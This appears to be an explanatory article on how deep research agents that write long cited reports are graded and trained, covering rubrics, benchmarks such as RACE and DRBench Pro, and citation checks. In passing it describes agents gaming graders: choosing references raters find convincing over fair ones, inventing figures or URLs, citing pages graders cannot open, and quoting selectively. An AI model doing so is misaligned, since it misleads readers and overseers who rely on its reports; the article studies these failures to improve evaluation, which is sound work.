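# Evaluating and training deep research agents that write long cited reports

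## What deep research agents do and why their reports are hard to grade

A deep research agent is a language model that takes a question, plans how to answer it, searches and reads the web over many steps, and writes a long report with citations. A run takes minutes, while an ordinary chatbot reply takes seconds. The report resembles an analyst's briefing, often several thousand words long with links to dozens of pages. People use these agents to assess markets, review scientific literature, look into a diagnosis or choose a car. To train these agents or choose between them, people have to judge which of two reports is better, and that is much harder than checking the answer to a quiz question.

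Google released its deep research tool first. Android Authority's *Gemini's latest tool promises to turn hours of research into mere minutes* (2024) dates the launch to December 11, 2024, as part of the Gemini Advanced subscription. OpenAI followed on February 2, 2025, with a tool that ran on a version of o3, its reasoning model at the time. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) gave a running time of 5 to 30 minutes and offered Pro subscribers up to 100 queries a month; by late April, free users had five a month. In December 2025, Google began offering developers a research agent built on Gemini 3 Pro, as *Google rolls out enhanced Gemini deep research* (2025) reported. In February 2026, OpenAI moved its tool to GPT-5.2 and let users limit searches to sites they trust, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Deep Research now runs on GPT-5.2*.

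By October 2026 a research mode was a standard feature of the big chatbots. TWiT's *ChatGPT vs. Gemini vs. Claude vs. Perplexity* (2026) lists one in each of the four: ChatGPT gives more runs to paying users, Gemini sets daily limits, Claude keeps the mode for paid plans, and Perplexity allows some free accounts one run a month. (The page carries the label "AI-generated, human-reviewed", so the details of the plans deserve a second look.)

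### One request, from question to report

Platformer's *ChatGPT's deep research might be the first good agent* describes a typical run. The writer asked how publishers can benefit from the Fediverse, a network of independently run social media servers that exchange posts through shared protocols. ChatGPT asked four clarifying questions, including whether the report should take the perspective of a legacy publisher or a digital-only outlet, and how much technical detail to include on the two competing protocols. It produced a 4,955-word report five minutes after the writer answered.

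OpenAI designed its agent to ask clarifying questions because people rarely put everything they want into a first message, and nobody wants to wait half an hour for a report on the wrong question. Isa Fulford, who leads the product with Josh Tobin, gave this explanation in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*. Google's agent addresses the same problem by drafting a multi-step research plan, which the user revises or approves before any searching starts, according to Google's *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini*. ChatGPT users gained an editable plan only in February 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Updates ChatGPT Deep Research with New Controls* (2026).

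The agent then searches in a loop. It sends a query to a search engine, reads some of the results, and compares what it found with what the user asked for to choose the next query. For example, if an explainer on one protocol mentions a newspaper that tried it, the agent may search for that newspaper next. If a line of inquiry leads nowhere, the agent tries another. OpenAI's agent can also run Python code, for instance to compute a percentage or draw a chart.

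A model can only work with a limited amount of text at a time, and an agent may open hundreds of pages in one run. Many agents therefore keep notes in the form of short summaries or copied passages, each with a record of the page it came from. If an agent keeps a fact but loses the record of its source, the fact can still go into the report, but the agent has to leave it uncited or attach a citation that may be wrong.

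Finally, the agent writes the report, which consists of claims. A claim is one factual statement, usually a sentence, that someone could check on its own. The agent attaches citations to many of these claims. A citation is normally a link to a page, though in some products it points to a specific passage.

### One model or a team of models

OpenAI's agent is a single model that makes all of these decisions itself. The company trained it end to end, which means the model practiced on whole research tasks and had to work out how to complete them. Alternatively, a programmer can set the sequence of steps in advance and call a language model at some of them. Tobin built agents that way at a startup before OpenAI. In the Sequoia Capital interview, he said the method produces a prototype quickly but fails in real use, because nobody can foresee every direction the research may take and because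 the models weren't trained to make the decisions required at each step. Fulford said a fixed sequence does make sense for a predictable workflow.

They were promoting a product, and the interview contains no head-to-head numbers. As of May 2026, the three top-ranked open-source systems on DeepResearch Bench, a public benchmark of research tasks, still divided the work among several agents, according to *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026). The roles are similar in all three. A searcher condenses the pages that a search engine returns into snippets or summaries. A researcher turns those into notes with citations. An orchestrator directs the others and assembles the final report. Nvidia's AI-Q adds a planner that drafts the outline. In MS-Agent, the orchestrator writes the plan before any searching begins, and a reporter later writes the text one chapter at a time.

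Dividing the work also lets developers use cheap models for most of the reading. MS-Agent uses GPT-5 nano for its searchers, GPT-5 mini for its reporter and GPT-5 for its orchestrator. AI-Q uses a frontier model for its top-level agent and a small open-weights model for its researcher.

Hirsch and colleagues compare the flow of information in systems with several agents to a game of telephone. Each handover compresses the material and can damage both the content and the citations. For example, an orchestrator writing a sentence about a newspaper's traffic may be working from notes on a summary of the page it cites. A single model has a milder version of this problem, since its history can grow too long and need cutting or summarising. But handovers can also help with grading, because the developer of an open system can compare what each agent received with what it passed on. Outsiders who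 grade a closed product get only the finished report and perhaps a summary of the steps.

### Policy, rollout, reward

Most of what follows depends on a few terms from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and score. The policy is the model in training. A rollout is one complete attempt by the policy at a task, with all its searches and its final report. Each rollout receives a number, the reward, and the training algorithm then changes the policy so that the choices made in high-reward rollouts become more likely. In symbols, training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that maximise the expected reward

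$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(\tau)\right],$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $\tau$ a rollout and $R(\tau)$ its reward. The basic method moves $\theta$ in the direction

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(\tau)\sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

Here $a_t$ is the policy's output at step $t$, such as a search query or the next word of the report, and $s_t$ is all the input available to the policy at that step.

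The second formula multiplies every step of the rollout by the same number, $R(\tau)$. If a report contains ninety sound sentences and one invented figure, and the grader overlooks the figure and gives a high score, the update makes the invented figure more likely along with the rest of the report. Practical algorithms refine the formula, but with only one score per report, they can't distinguish the good sentences from the bad one.

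The mathematics allows any source of reward. For long reports, the reward usually comes from a judge, which is a language model that scores a report or decides whether a source supports a claim. To score a report, the judge needs a rubric, which is a list of written criteria, often weighted. A rubric for the Fediverse report might include points for comparing the two protocols and for naming a publisher that has tried one of them. Developers can use the same judge and rubric to evaluate a finished agent. Training is more demanding because the policy adapts to whatever the judge rewards, even when the judge is wrong.

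### Why a short answer is easy to grade

OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the product's safety document, gives the example of using the agent's Python tool to work out what share of the gold medals at the 2012 Olympics went to Sweden. The question has one correct answer, so a program can compare the agent's number with a stored one, or a judge can do it if the wording varies. This costs so little that a developer can repeat it a million times.

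Even this has problems once the agent can read the live web. For GAIA, a benchmark of real-world questions, OpenAI found that the correct answers had leaked widely online, and it had to block several sites so that the agent could not look them up. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, the agent sometimes correctly listed more children of a well-known person than the outdated stored answer did. OpenAI concluded that the measured hallucination rate of 13% overstated the true rate. Both faults can be fixed by blocking sites or correcting the stored answers.

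A report can't be graded against a stored answer. Even though OpenAI's product writes reports, the public benchmarks on its launch page were tests like GAIA and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions with multiple-choice or short answers. For longer work, OpenAI cited an internal evaluation in which domain experts judged that the agent had automated hours of difficult manual investigation. According to the system card, longer and more nuanced answers are harder to grade at scale. OpenAI's training tasks included some with known answers and open-ended ones with rubrics.

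### What makes a report different

Deep research reports are hard to grade partly because many different reports can answer the same question well. A report on the Fediverse, for example, could open with the economics of audience ownership or with a comparison of protocols, and it could run to two thousand words or six thousand. A grader who scores reports by how much their wording overlaps with one reference report will penalize good reports that differ from it. Researchers found this problem well before deep research agents existed. In 2021, Krishna and colleagues showed that ROUGE-L, a standard measure of word overlap, was not meaningful even for paragraph-length answers.

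The grader also doesn't know the facts. People use these agents to find recent or obscure information, and a model judge's own knowledge stops at its training cutoff. Human raters are not much better placed. A rater who reads in a report that a publisher gained 40,000 followers in a month can't tell from the sentence whether the number is real. A correct citation doesn't settle it, since the cited page may be repeating a rumour. When OpenAI launched its deep research agent, it listed trouble distinguishing authoritative information from rumours among the agent's limitations, along with often failing to convey uncertainty.

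Omissions are worse because there is nothing on the page to check. In October 2026, the presenter Mikah Sargent gave four research modes the same question about fitting a heat pump in a Sacramento house. According to TWiT's *Is AI Deep Research Worth the Wait?* (2026), he compared how long the tools took, where they looked, what they missed and how much cleanup each report needed. Timing a run is easy, but to notice that a report left out a local rebate, he would have to know about the rebate already or redo the research himself. A reader who relies on the agent usually won't know about the rebate or have repeated the research.

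### WebGPT: references for the sake of the rater

The idea of using citations to help with this came from work on training, about three years before the products. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) wanted to train OpenAI's GPT-3 on human judgements of paragraph-length answers, so they needed raters to be able to judge accuracy. Checking arbitrary claims from scratch is slow, and two raters may well disagree. They therefore had the model collect evidence as it went, and asked raters the narrower question of whether those sources supported the answer.

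The model used a text-only browser. At each step it received a written summary of its current state (the question, the visible part of the current page, and its past actions) and issued one command: run a Bing search, follow a link, find text on the page, scroll, go back, or quote a passage. Quoting stored the passage with the page's title and domain name. When the model ended browsing or reached a limit on actions or the total length of its quotes, it received the question and the quotes and wrote its answer from them.

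Contractors supplied around 6,000 demonstrations of people using the browser and around 21,500 comparisons between pairs of model answers, nearly all on questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", a forum on Reddit. The demonstrations taught the model to browse. The comparisons trained a reward model, which is a network that predicts human preferences by giving each answer a score $r$, such that

$$P(\text{raters prefer } A \text{ to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

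A one-point lead in the reward model's score means that raters should prefer the answer about 73% of the time. The best system generated 64 answers to each question and returned the one with the highest score. Raters preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time (with the model's references removed for fairness). Reinforcement learning against the same reward model helped less. It won 58% of comparisons with the model trained only to imitate demonstrations, while picking the best of 64 answers won 68%.

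Even with the evidence laid out, raters took about 10 minutes per comparison. The full procedure was to judge how trustworthy each source was and how well each claim was supported, then give an overall verdict, but the steps before the verdict were usually optional. Raters agreed with one another 73% of the time. Nakano and colleagues also noted that training a model on raters' approval gives it an incentive to pick references that raters will find convincing, whether or not these represent the evidence fairly. They expected this problem to get worse with more capable models.

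### GopherCite: a quote the model cannot invent

A few months later, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) introduced GopherCite, a DeepMind system that tied claims more closely to their evidence. Built on the 280-billion-parameter Gopher model, it answered each question with a claim, the title of a page and one quote from that page. While the model was quoting, the software restricted its output to text that appeared in the source, so it could not invent a quotation. Human raters judged whether the quote supported the claim.

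Raters judged whether each response was plausible, meaning a reasonable, on-topic reply, and whether it was supported, meaning the quote alone was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. The reward model, trained on about 33,000 rated pairs, received only the quote, not the full page, so that it scored responses from the same evidence as the raters.

On 115 factual questions that people had typed into Google, raters judged 80% of the best version's answers both plausible and supported. Human-written answers with human-chosen evidence reached 83.5%, but the sample is too small to show a clear difference. On 121 questions from the Reddit forum, which call for explanations, the system scored 67%. It could also decline to answer when the reward model's score was low. When it skipped the 30% of questions with the lowest scores, its results rose to about 90% on the Google questions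 and 80% on the Reddit questions.

Menick and colleagues also tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions written to invite false answers. Raters judged 59.3% of its responses plausible and supported, but only 22.2% were truthful and informative by the benchmark's standard. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. The quote was genuine, and the raters accepted it as support. Checking that a source supports a claim doesn't establish that the source is right, or that it describes the real world. It also doesn't catch selective evidence. A quote from one study looks convincing to a rater who doesn't know that several other studies failed to replicate the result.

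### From a paragraph to a report

Both projects asked raters to look at a short answer with its evidence beside it. A sample answer printed in the WebGPT paper has about 130 words and five references, while a deep research report has thousands of words and 40 to 110 links, depending on the product. If a rater needed 5 minutes for one WebGPT answer (half of a 10-minute comparison), the 4,955-word report on the Fediverse would take about three hours at the same pace. WebGPT's 21,500 comparisons come to roughly 3,600 hours of work, and the same number of comparisons between reports of that length would take about 136,000 hours. These estimates are crude, and raters would surely skim to save time, but raters who skim can miss invented figures.

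Raters also have to do more to check a claim than they did with GopherCite, which showed them the supporting quote. Menick and colleagues criticised an earlier Google system, LaMDA, for showing only a web address, because that leaves users to verify the claim themselves. Reports have largely gone back to links. Some products point to the relevant passage, but the rater still has to open the page and read enough of the surrounding text to understand it.

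The claims in these reports are also harder to support. A single quote can establish where the ancestors of the domestic goat came from, but showing that one protocol suits small publishers better than another takes several sources and an argument. Negative claims are harder still. The GopherCite paper gives the example that no US president was ever an AI researcher, which is easy to believe but unlikely to be stated in any single passage. Reports are full of both kinds of claim, because comparing things and ruling them out is a large part of what people want from research.

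Developers now use LLM judges for most of the rating and split the work into two tasks. In the first, a judge decides whether a cited source supports the claim, much as WebGPT's human raters did. In the second, a judge scores the whole report against criteria that someone must write beforehand.

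## Writing the criteria a report is graded on

Anyone writing a rubric must decide whether to use the same criteria for reports on different topics, whether to award points for clear writing, and whether to score each report alone or against another. Benchmarks differ on all three choices, and the differences can change which agent ranks first.

### Who writes the criteria

People wrote all the questions and criteria in *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). One person drafted a question and its criteria, a reviewer revised the draft with them until both were satisfied, and a third person who hadn't worked on it before made the final adjustments. The dataset has 101 questions and 2,593 criteria, with 20 to 43 criteria per question. Writing and reviewing the questions and criteria took more than 2,800 hours, or a little over an hour per criterion. Sharma and colleagues define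 an expert as someone with a strong technical or scientific background who is good at designing and evaluating tasks. The writers kept to topics they knew, but they weren't specialists in the field of each question.

Much of what such people contribute is knowledge of what readers need but don't ask for. For example, a report on a medical treatment should mention side effects even if the question doesn't. The agents that Sharma and colleagues tested, including Google's and OpenAI's, each met less than 68% of the criteria on average, mainly because they missed this kind of implicit context or reasoned poorly about what they found.

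It takes less work to start from an article that an expert has already written. DeepResearch Bench II, a benchmark built this way, has 9,430 criteria. According to *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), which describes an agent from the Chinese company Meituan, the criteria were extracted automatically from investigative articles and revised by hand, and experts spent more than 400 hours reviewing them. That is about two and a half minutes per criterion, which is enough time to reject a bad one but probably not to notice that an important one is missing.

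Having a language model write the whole rubric is cheaper still. Sharma and colleagues object that this is circular when the judge is also a language model, and that human review may not fix it, because reviewers who start from a model's draft tend to stay close to it. Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* that a model working only from the question tends to write criteria about surface qualities such as clarity and coherence, and can't require a fact that it doesn't know.

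To solve this, Mei and colleagues have the model do research before it writes the rubric. The model searches for several rounds, basing each query on earlier results, to find out what a good answer must get right. It collects facts, requirements and common mistakes, then turns them into criteria that a judge can check one at a time. In one of their examples, about attention (the mechanism that language models use to relate words to one another), a criterion might require the response to cover at least two efficient versions of attention. Another might forbid the claim that standard attention takes $O(n \log n)$ time for a text of length $n$ (it takes $O(n^2)$). They built the method for training, and their main results are the scores of the trained models.

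### General or specific criteria

General criteria take little effort to write, and they make scores on different questions easier to compare. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (Fan, Niu et al., 2025) scores the quality of every report from 0 to 4 on comprehensiveness, coherence, clarity, insight and overall quality. *DEER* (2025) is more detailed, with 7 dimensions, 25 sub-dimensions and 46 criteria, such as whether the report includes the requested items and specifies its scope and limitations. But a general rubric leaves the hardest part to the judge, which has to know what a report on heat pumps, for example, should cover in order to decide whether it is comprehensive.

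*RubricAtlas* (2026) collects requirements that recur across expert reports of the same type. For example, an analysis of any company should probably discuss its competitors.

In *ReportLogic*, Zhao, Huan and colleagues (2026) asked trained annotators to compare the quality of reasoning in pairs of reports. Without a rubric, the annotators agreed 70.1% of the time. General definitions of eight aspects of good reasoning raised this to 78.7%, and criteria adapted to the question and the two reports raised it to 81.7%. Most of the gain therefore came from the general definitions. The experiment may understate how much specific criteria help in judging content, because a definition of good reasoning applies across topics, but a judge couldn't learn from a general definition which rebate a report on heat pumps should mention.

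### Content only, or style too

Readers care about style, and a badly organised report wastes their time. But if a single score covers both content and style, a report can make up for missing facts with fluent writing. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the field and found that some benchmarks include structure and formatting in the rubric, while others restrict the rubric to content and measure anything else separately.

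One case study is ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark whose rubric covers only content. It has 200 computer science questions from real users, half for development and half for testing. Claude Opus 4 pools candidate points for each question, and an automatic step merges them into a list of points that a correct answer must include. A judge then computes two measures of content. Answer recall is the share of required points that the report covers, and answer relevance is the share of its paragraphs that directly address the question. For example, if a report covers 7 of 10 required points and 30 of its 40 paragraphs are relevant, its recall is 0.70 and its relevance is 0.75. The overall score is the average of these two measures and two measures of citation quality.

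Grading on recall alone would favour very long reports, since every extra page is another chance to cover a required point. Grading on relevance as well counters this, but only by penalizing off-topic padding. Hwang and colleagues added relevance because they noticed that agents strayed off topic more often than they hallucinated outright. An agent can still repeat the same relevant finding in five sections without losing points. Fan and colleagues measure repetition separately by having a judge compare pairs of paragraphs. They limit the judge to 30 pairs per report, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the length (a report with 100 paragraphs has 4,950).

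### The weighted rubric score

The judge's verdicts on individual criteria have to be combined into one score. Sharma and colleagues give each criterion a weight between −5 and 5. Weights of ±4 or ±5 mark mandatory criteria, and weights closer to zero mark optional ones. Negative weights are for faults, such as an incorrect statement or a tangent.

With weights like these, the usual score is the sum of weight times judgement, divided by the sum of the positive weights:

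$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and the judgement $m_i$ is 1 if the report satisfies the criterion, 0.5 if it partly satisfies it, and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose the rubric for the Fediverse report has four criteria:

- compares the two protocols (weight 3)
- names a publisher that tried one and gives the result (weight 2)
- discusses the cost of moderation (weight 1)
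- claims that every publisher must run its own server (weight −2)

The report compares the protocols well, names a publisher but gives no result, ignores moderation, and makes the false claim about servers. The judgements are therefore 1, 0.5, 0 and 1. The last 1 is bad news, because it means that the fault is present. The score is

$$S = \frac{3 \cdot 1 + 2 \cdot 0.5 + 1 \cdot 0 - 2 \cdot 1}{3 + 2 + 1} = \frac{2}{6} \approx 0.33.$$

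Without the false claim, the score would be 4/6, or 0.67. A perfect report scores 1. A report with enough faults can score below zero, because negative weights count only in the numerator.

This formula can let many small successes hide a serious failure. If the positive weights add up to 70, a report that misses only one mandatory criterion of weight 5 can still score 0.93. Anyone who cares about the mandatory criteria should look at them separately.

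### RACE: scoring against a reference report

The weighted score can be computed for one report alone. Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, found in preliminary experiments that a judge looking at one report at a time tends to give everything high marks. They therefore designed RACE, a method that scores each report relative to another. The benchmark has 100 tasks, 50 in Chinese and 50 in English, which experienced specialists wrote across 22 fields. RACE handles each task as follows:

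1. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads the task and assigns weights to comprehensiveness, depth, instruction following and readability. It does this several times, and the software averages the results.
2. Within each of these dimensions, the judge writes criteria for this particular task, with weights that add up to 1.
3. The software cleans up the citation formatting, because long or complex citations can disturb the judge.
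4. The judge reads the report together with a reference report on the same task and scores both on every criterion.
5. The software combines the scores into a weighted total for each report and computes the final score from the two totals.

If $T$ is the total for the report and $R$ the total for the reference, the final score is

$$S_{\text{RACE}} = \frac{T}{T + R}.$$

Du and colleagues multiply the score by 100, so 50 means the report did as well as the reference. In their original results, Gemini's deep research tool scored 48.88, OpenAI's 46.98, Perplexity's 42.25 and Grok's 40.24.

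The formula narrows the gaps between scores. OpenAI's 46.98 corresponds to about 89% of the reference's total, and Grok's 40.24 to about 67%. These conversions are approximate because the published scores are averages over tasks. Du and colleagues advise readers to look at rankings and proportional differences instead of absolute values. The formula also leaves little room for higher scores. If the judge marks out of 10 and gives the reference an 8, even a perfect report scores only 55.6.

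A relative score can't show whether a report is good. A report scores 50 whether it and the reference both earn 3 out of 10 or both earn 9. The comparison also won't reveal a mistake that both make or a fact that both leave out.

RACE scores also depend on the reference reports, which Du and colleagues took from the April 2025 version of Gemini's deep research tool. Gemini's score of nearly 50 is therefore about what we would expect when a system is compared with itself, and the judge is also a Gemini model. Meituan's team was still using RACE in September 2026, when it scored its LongCat agent on all 100 tasks, and *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* mentions the April 2025 snapshot. Keeping the old references lets readers compare scores over time, but a high score in 2026 mostly means that an agent writes better reports than Google's did in spring 2025.

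### DRBench Pro: hundreds of criteria per question

*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) grades reports only on coverage. Each set of questions comes from a tree of Wikipedia articles, built by starting from one article, such as the one on the Hugo Award or the Cunard Line, and following links for three steps. Claude Opus 4.8 chooses which linked articles to keep, 50 for the starting article and up to five for each article after that. The model then picks three groups of ten branches from each tree and writes a research question for each group. For every link in those branches, it also writes one criterion, which requires the report to cover the relation between the two linked subjects. The agents see the question but not the criteria.

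This yields 144 tasks in 24 domains and 44,102 criteria, or about 306 per task. With so many criteria, a plain average can give the same score to a report that touches on everything and one that follows a few topics a long way. Huang and colleagues therefore compute breadth and depth separately, working from the ends of the branches toward the starting article. At each article $v$ that has further links below it,

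$$B(v) = 0.6\,x(v) + 0.4\,b(v),$$
$$D(v) = 0.25\,x(v) + 0.75\,d(v)\,\bigl[0.75 + 0.25\,x(v)\bigr].$$

Here $x(v)$ is 1 if the report fully covers the link leading to $v$ and 0 otherwise. $b(v)$ is the unweighted average of the breadth scores one step further out, and $d(v)$ is a weighted average of the depth scores there, in which the highest score gets the most weight and each score after it gets half the weight of the one before. At the end of a branch, the breadth and depth scores both equal $x(v)$.

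For example, suppose two links lead on from $v$ and the report covers one of them. If the report also covers the link to $v$, the breadth is 0.8 and the depth 0.75. If it skips that link, the breadth falls to 0.2 and the depth to 0.375. The breadth score for the whole task is a plain average over the ten branches, while the depth score again gives more weight to the best ones. Overall coverage is the geometric mean of breadth and depth, $\sqrt{BD}$, so a report needs both to score well.

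Claude Opus 5 with web search had the highest coverage of the 16 systems tested, at 57.04%, followed by Grok 4.5 at 50.98% and o3 Deep Research at 49.45%. Length alone doesn't explain the ranking, since Grok's reports averaged about 1,700 words, while those from Perplexity's deep research tool averaged about 9,000 and reached only 46.06%.

It's hard to say what 57% means, though, and the ranking of systems seems much more trustworthy than the percentages. Four fifths of the criteria concern links at the third step from the starting article, and someone with a question about the Cunard Line may not want many of those in the report. The choice of links also depends on the model that builds the tree. When Huang and colleagues had another model, Kimi K2.6, rebuild ten of the tasks, Claude Opus 5's score on them fell from 56.84% to 40.20%, and the scores of three other systems fell by 12 to 18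 points. Claude still had the highest average score, but its lead over Grok shrank, and their average ranks were almost equal (1.8 and 1.9). The original criteria came from a Claude model, which may have helped Claude a little.

With this many criteria, the judge has to give 44,102 verdicts per system, or about 706,000 for the 16 systems, not counting repeats or checks.

### CompareDR: a checklist and a comparison

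*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) scores reports both individually and in pairs. It uses 40 tasks from DeepResearch Bench, DeepResearch Bench II and ResearchRubrics, and reports from nine systems. Models drafted the criteria, and human reviewers selected and revised them. A judge applies 776 of the criteria to one report at a time, on a scale from 1 to 5. The other 323 are guidelines for comparing two reports, with five possible verdicts from clearly worse to clearly better.

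A judge can check whether a report does what the question asked without seeing another report, so the criteria for this are all single-report criteria. Reasoning, synthesis and nearly all of readability are judged by comparing reports. Wu and colleagues give the example of two reports on Japan's elderly consumers. One estimates total demand up to 2050 under three scenarios, and the other describes different groups of consumers and what each might buy. Both could pass a checklist, but when comparing them the judge must decide which analysis helps more with the question and point to the passages behind the decision. The judge sees each pair in both orders and can ask for a search when a claim seems important enough to verify.

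ChatGPT Deep Research, running on GPT-6, leads with 83.08 out of 100, followed by Meituan's LongCat-DeepResearch with 82.62 and Kimi with 78.86. Claude's research mode, running on Opus 5, is fourth with 66.93, although the same model with ordinary web search leads DRBench Pro. The different setups may explain some of this difference in ranking, but the two benchmarks also reward very different things.

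The order of the top two depends on how much readability counts. Responsiveness and evidence each make up 30% of the total, and insight and readability 20% each. Dropping readability and rescaling the rest puts LongCat ahead of ChatGPT, 86.6 to 85.8. Several of CompareDR's creators work at Meituan and helped write the LongCat report.

The comparative half of the score has the same limitation as RACE because it depends on the other reports in the pool. Adding a weak system to the benchmark would raise every other system's score, but a pool of nine is less arbitrary than a single reference.

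Comparing reports also takes many tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often a word). The evaluation used at least 688 million, or about 1.9 million per report. Nine systems make 36 pairs per task, and eighteen would make 153. Wu and colleagues estimate that comparing a new system with two existing systems instead of six would save 64% of the additional tokens and change its total score by about 0.3 points on average.

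Wu and colleagues also tested whether their method, CompareDR, and RACE can detect changes in quality. A model wrote a better, a worse and an equivalent version of each of 40 reports, and people confirmed the results. CompareDR detected 32 of the 40 improvements, against 12 for RACE, but only 19 of the 40 degradations, against 20 for RACE. The cut-offs were tuned on these same reports, so the results may overstate how well the methods perform.

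### False statements, weak logic and unknown points

A false statement can go unpenalized if no criterion covers it. Fan and colleagues extracted an average of 109 claim-source pairs from each OpenAI report, while ResearchRubrics has about 26 criteria per question. Even if every criterion tested a different claim, about three quarters of the claims in such a report would go unchecked. Negative criteria catch only mistakes that the rubric's author foresaw, and an author is unlikely to foresee that an agent will invent 40,000 new followers for a publisher. The invented number might even earn points if a criterion requires the report to support its argument with figures. Many benchmarks therefore check citations separately.

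Even when every statement is true, the conclusion may not follow. A report could correctly state that a publisher joined the Fediverse in March and that its traffic rose in April, then conclude that joining caused the rise. A criterion that requires the report to discuss the effect on traffic would count this as a success. Zhao and colleagues designed ReportLogic to find such problems. It covers eight aspects of reasoning in three groups:

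- **Organisation:** whether the report takes a clear position, gives each section a purpose and avoids contradicting itself.
- **Flow:** whether it introduces ideas before using them and connects each step to the next.
- **Argument:** whether it gives relevant evidence, explains why the evidence supports the conclusion, and mentions limits and alternatives.

ReportLogic doesn't check facts, so it can't replace a content rubric. Zhao and colleagues examined reports that often lost comparisons and found claims that were individually plausible but couldn't all be true, smooth transitions between barely related ideas, and causes asserted without any mechanism.

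A rubric for logic still needs a judge that can detect gaps in reasoning. Zhao and colleagues added flaws to reports in a sample of 300 cases and checked whether judges preferred the flawed report. OpenAI's o3 preferred it unusually often when the flaw was a missing link between evidence and conclusion, or between neighbouring sentences. The researchers suggest that models trained to reason tend to fill in the missing step.

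Finally, a rubric can't include what its author didn't know. If Sacramento introduces a heat pump rebate after the rubric is written, an agent that finds it gets no credit for it, and an agent that repeats the old rules may get full marks. Having a model search before it writes the rubric reduces this problem, but only for what the search finds. Comparing two reports can also help, because a judge can then give credit for a useful finding that nobody expected.

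## Checking whether the cited sources support the claims

A citation check is meant to catch false statements that a rubric misses. Software splits the report into claims, sets aside those that don't need a source, pairs the rest with their citations and downloads the cited pages. A judge then decides whether each page supports its claim, and the software combines the verdicts into a score. Two benchmarks that implement these steps differently can give the same report very different scores.

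### Splitting the report into claims

Suppose the Fediverse report contains the sentence "The newspaper joined in March 2024 and gained 40,000 followers within a month." The cited page gives the date but not the follower count. The sentence fails if it counts as one claim, but if the software splits it into two, the claim about the date passes and the claim about followers fails.

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had 34 annotators check answers from Bing Chat, Perplexity and two other early AI search engines sentence by sentence. They knew that one sentence can contain several claims (their example is that cups can be made of glass or plastic), but left units smaller than a sentence to later work.

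*DEER* uses software to split each sentence into separate facts and replace pronouns with names, so that the judge can understand each claim on its own. Human annotators who did the same found 728 claims in two reports.

Checking smaller units locates errors more precisely, but it can also inflate a report's score. A sentence that gives a newspaper's name, city, founding year and an invented number of followers scores zero when judged as a whole, but 75% when each fact is judged separately. *Dr.Credit* (2026), a method for training research agents, gives the judge the whole claim. The judge breaks it into separate facts and gives a partial score if the source directly supports some but not all of them.

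### Deciding which claims need a source

Liu and colleagues required a source for every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what seems obvious to one reader may not to another. They exempted only things like a chatbot's remarks about itself and its questions to the user. This rule is easy to apply, but it penalizes a report for leaving common knowledge uncited.

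*ReportBench* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) excludes common knowledge from its citation check. *DEER* also excludes passages that recap the report and the report's own conclusions. Excluding those conclusions seems fair, since no web page can contain a conclusion that the agent has just reached. But the most important sentence in the Fediverse report may be its advice to choose one protocol over another, and a citation check will skip that advice if the software classes it as the report's own conclusion.

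The sorting also introduces errors. On the question of whether a claim needs checking against a source, the model that *DEER* uses reached an F1 score of 79 out of 100 against human labels. (F1 is a combined measure that falls both when the model misses claims and when it includes wrong ones.)

### Pairing claims with citations

Many writers put one citation at the end of a paragraph without showing how much of the paragraph it covers. Liu and colleagues counted a citation only for the sentence that contains it. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) apply a citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage. Their software finds citations from the text's formatting, without a language model, so it always produces the same pairs of sentences and citations from the same report.

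A three-sentence passage might have one citation at the end, to a page that supports only the last sentence. Liu and colleagues would count one good citation and two uncited sentences, so 100% of the citations are good. Onweller and colleagues would count three claim-source pairs, two of which fail, so 33% are good.

### Fetching the page

The grader's software can't open some pages because of a paywall, a CAPTCHA or a block on automated traffic. Onweller and colleagues give these links a zero for accessibility, the same as dead ones. An agent can therefore lose points for citing a subscription newspaper or a medical journal when a free blog would have passed. But if such pages are left out of the score, an agent could protect a weak claim by citing a page that no grader can open.

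*DEER* gives these cases a separate label, "error". Two people checked 100 randomly chosen claims for its test set and found 82 supported and 5 unsupported. The other 13 were presumably errors. If so, 82% of the claims were supported when errors are counted as failures, and 94% when they are excluded.

A link may also fail because the agent made it up. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) treats this as a separate question from whether the source supports the claim, and argues that checks of support assume the page exists. A grader who counts invented URLs and paywalled pages as the same failure can't tell a fabricated source from a good one that requires a login.

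Once the page is open, the grader must decide how much of it to show the judge. Hwang and colleagues use excerpts that the research agent itself supplies, and give half credit if only the title of the source is available. Excerpts take little work to check, but the agent chooses them. It might quote a sentence saying that a newspaper's traffic rose by 40% but omit the next sentence, which says that the newspaper later withdrew the figure.

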